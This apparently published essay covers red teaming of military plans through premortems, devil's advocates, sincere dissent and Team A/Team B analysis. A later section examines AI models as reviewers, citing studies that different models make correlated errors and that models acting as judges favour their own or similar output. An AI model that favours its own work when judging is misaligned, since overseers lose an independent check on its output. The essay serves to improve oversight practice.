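In a premortem, people imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method to draw out doubts that people keep to themselves in meetings.

NATO planners used a premortem during the exercise Steadfast Jazz in 2013. About 60 people attended, too many for a discussion, so the facilitator used a questionnaire to tell them that the plan had been "a complete failure" and ask for the main cause. They had 24 hours to reply anonymously, and the facilitator received 33 replies, sorted them into themes and counted repeats. The fear that NATO would have too few forces if its opponents attacked at the same time came up six times. A small team that included the officer responsible for the plan judged which concerns were valid. Planners then revised the plan to cope with a simultaneous attack and to depend less on Red Sea supply routes.

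Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem with 178 people who reviewed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. That helps only if they had been overconfident, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone's plan got better.

For a premortem, the red team needs the planners' private doubts. The captain who rounded up the fuel figure can admit it on an anonymous card. An officer who first saw the figure in an agent's draft an hour ago has no such inside knowledge, but he can still draw on experience, for example by writing that fuel convoys always get lost at night. He may also be franker, since criticizing an agent's draft offends nobody in the room. A brigade can't spare NATO's 24 hours, but it could fit in ten minutes of silent writing before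 the murder board. If the staff also wants an agent's list of possible failures, collecting the officers' cards first would keep the agent's ideas from shaping theirs.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate is someone the group appoints to argue against its preferred plan. Under NATO's procedure, the advocate studies the main line of reasoning, picks an assumption that looks weak, reviews the evidence for it, looks for evidence against it, and presents the findings to the group. NATO recommends choosing someone the group respects and giving them a name tag that shows the role. It also warns that the technique can strengthen commitment to a disastrous plan, because people come away believing they have considered every viewpoint.

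Schwenk, whose work NATO recommends as further reading, combined the results of earlier laboratory experiments in 1990 and concluded that appointing a devil's advocate led to better decisions than simply following an expert's recommendation. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found that sincere disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favorite option. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and tracked what further information each group asked for. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate.

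*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role.

A dissenter can help a group decide better even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates, and no member had enough information to identify the best one alone. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members disagreed chose the best candidate significantly more often, even when every member had started with a wrong choice.

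These were short tasks in small groups, and none involved military staffs or AI-drafted plans. Still, the results suggest that AI drafting has a drawback a red team can't easily fix. When an intelligence officer and an operations officer each work on the problem by hand, they often reach different answers and believe them. When both start from the same agent's draft, they may have nothing to disagree about. Telling the agent to attack its own plan produces an appointed critic, which is weaker than one who sincerely disagrees.

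A staff with more time can create some real disagreement by having two groups of officers work separately before they see any draft. In what NATO calls Team A/Team B analysis, each team builds the best case for one position and a jury of outsiders hears both. The staff of NATO's operational headquarters used it to settle the future status of one of its commands. Two teams of about 15 people each had 45 minutes to present, then ten minutes to attack the other side's case and ten to defend their own. The session took an afternoon, after days of preparation. A brigade could do something similar in half an hour by having two officers separately sketch on a map where they would put the reserve.

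### When one AI reviews another

A staff without a red team may want to use an AI agent as one. An agent costs little, and a strong model will find many mistakes that a tired officer would miss. Its value as a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same mistakes as the first reviewer.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If their misses are correlated, that chance is p² + r × p × (1 − p), where p is each reviewer's chance of missing the flaw and r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 22 percent. Out of every 100 flaws, the first reviewer misses 30, and the second catches about eight of those, compared with 21 if their misses were independent.

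The table compares possible second reviewers for a model that misses 30 of every 100 flaws.

| Second reviewer | Flaws that both miss, per 100 |
|---|---|
| Copy of the same model that misses exactly the same flaws | 30 |
| Different model, misses 30 percent, correlation 0.6 | 22 |
| Officer who misses 50 percent, independently | 15 |
| Different model, misses 30 percent, independently | 9 |

An officer can add more than a second model does, even if he is a much worse reviewer. One who misses 70 percent of flaws would still leave 21 undetected, slightly fewer than a second model that tends to miss the same flaws as the first. This holds only if he forms his own view before reading the model's review. Otherwise he will probably check the same things. Officers who attended the same schools also share some blind spots.

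Measurements suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60 percent describes which wrong answer the models chose, not how often both were wrong, so it is not the same as the 0.6 in the calculation. Still, it means agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks.

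*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. It also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both studies used models older than those of late 2026 and relied largely on standard test questions, so neither gives a correlation that a staff could use for flaws in an order. If the trend has continued, a review by a second company's model is less independent than it used to be.

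Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models used as judges tended to favor their own output. A staff could run into this bias if it asks its agent to compare a course of action the agent wrote with one the plans officer drew up by hand.

Removing the names from the two plans may not be enough. In the same experiments, the better a model was at recognizing its own writing, the more strongly it favored that writing. It is safer to ask the model for a list of differences that officers can check, such as the fuel each plan needs and the hour the reserve arrives. The staff can then rank the plans.

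### AI as the questioner

An agent is better used to question a plan than to judge it, because its mistakes in questioning do less harm. If it wrongly reports that a plan has no serious flaws, the staff may stop looking for them. An officer can dismiss a pointless question in a minute, and a question the agent fails to ask leaves the staff no worse off, provided the officers also ask their own.

The Fort Polk staff used AI in this way, and the captains recommend it for red teaming generally. The Modern War Institute article reports that one of their executive officer's questions was about the brigade's biggest vulnerability while one unit passed forward through another's lines. The agent did not need to have the answer, because the question was for the brigade's own officers.

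Playing the enemy is harder for an AI than writing a list of questions, because the moves have to form a coherent strategy, while each question stands alone. Oren cites a 2023 trial in which the US Marine Corps Forces Reserve used ChatGPT as the enemy side in a war game. Its recommendations looked impressive individually but did not support one another. That model is several generations old, so the trial is a poor guide to what a current one could do.

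A staff can question the plan with a different model from the one that drafted it, which can make the two less likely to miss the same things. It can also give the questioning model the division's order and the intelligence reports, but not the plan, and ask it to list the issues any plan for this mission would have to settle. A model that reads the finished plan first is more likely to ask about things the plan already discusses. If the list includes the western road and the plan barely mentions it, the red team can start by asking about the road.

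Denzel found that models tend to produce plans that spread effort evenly across the objectives, which hides the choice a commander has to make between them. So a red team can also ask which objective the brigade will give up first if it loses a battalion. If the plan doesn't specify one, the commander has to choose.

An agent can easily write 200 questions, but a staff with 12 hours between its two main briefings has time to answer perhaps ten. The executive officer has to choose them, preferably by how many soldiers a wrong answer would endanger. The officers should then answer from their own knowledge and the source documents. If the logistics officer instead puts a question to the agent that wrote the sustainment annex, the staff is relying on the same drafter whose work it is trying to test.
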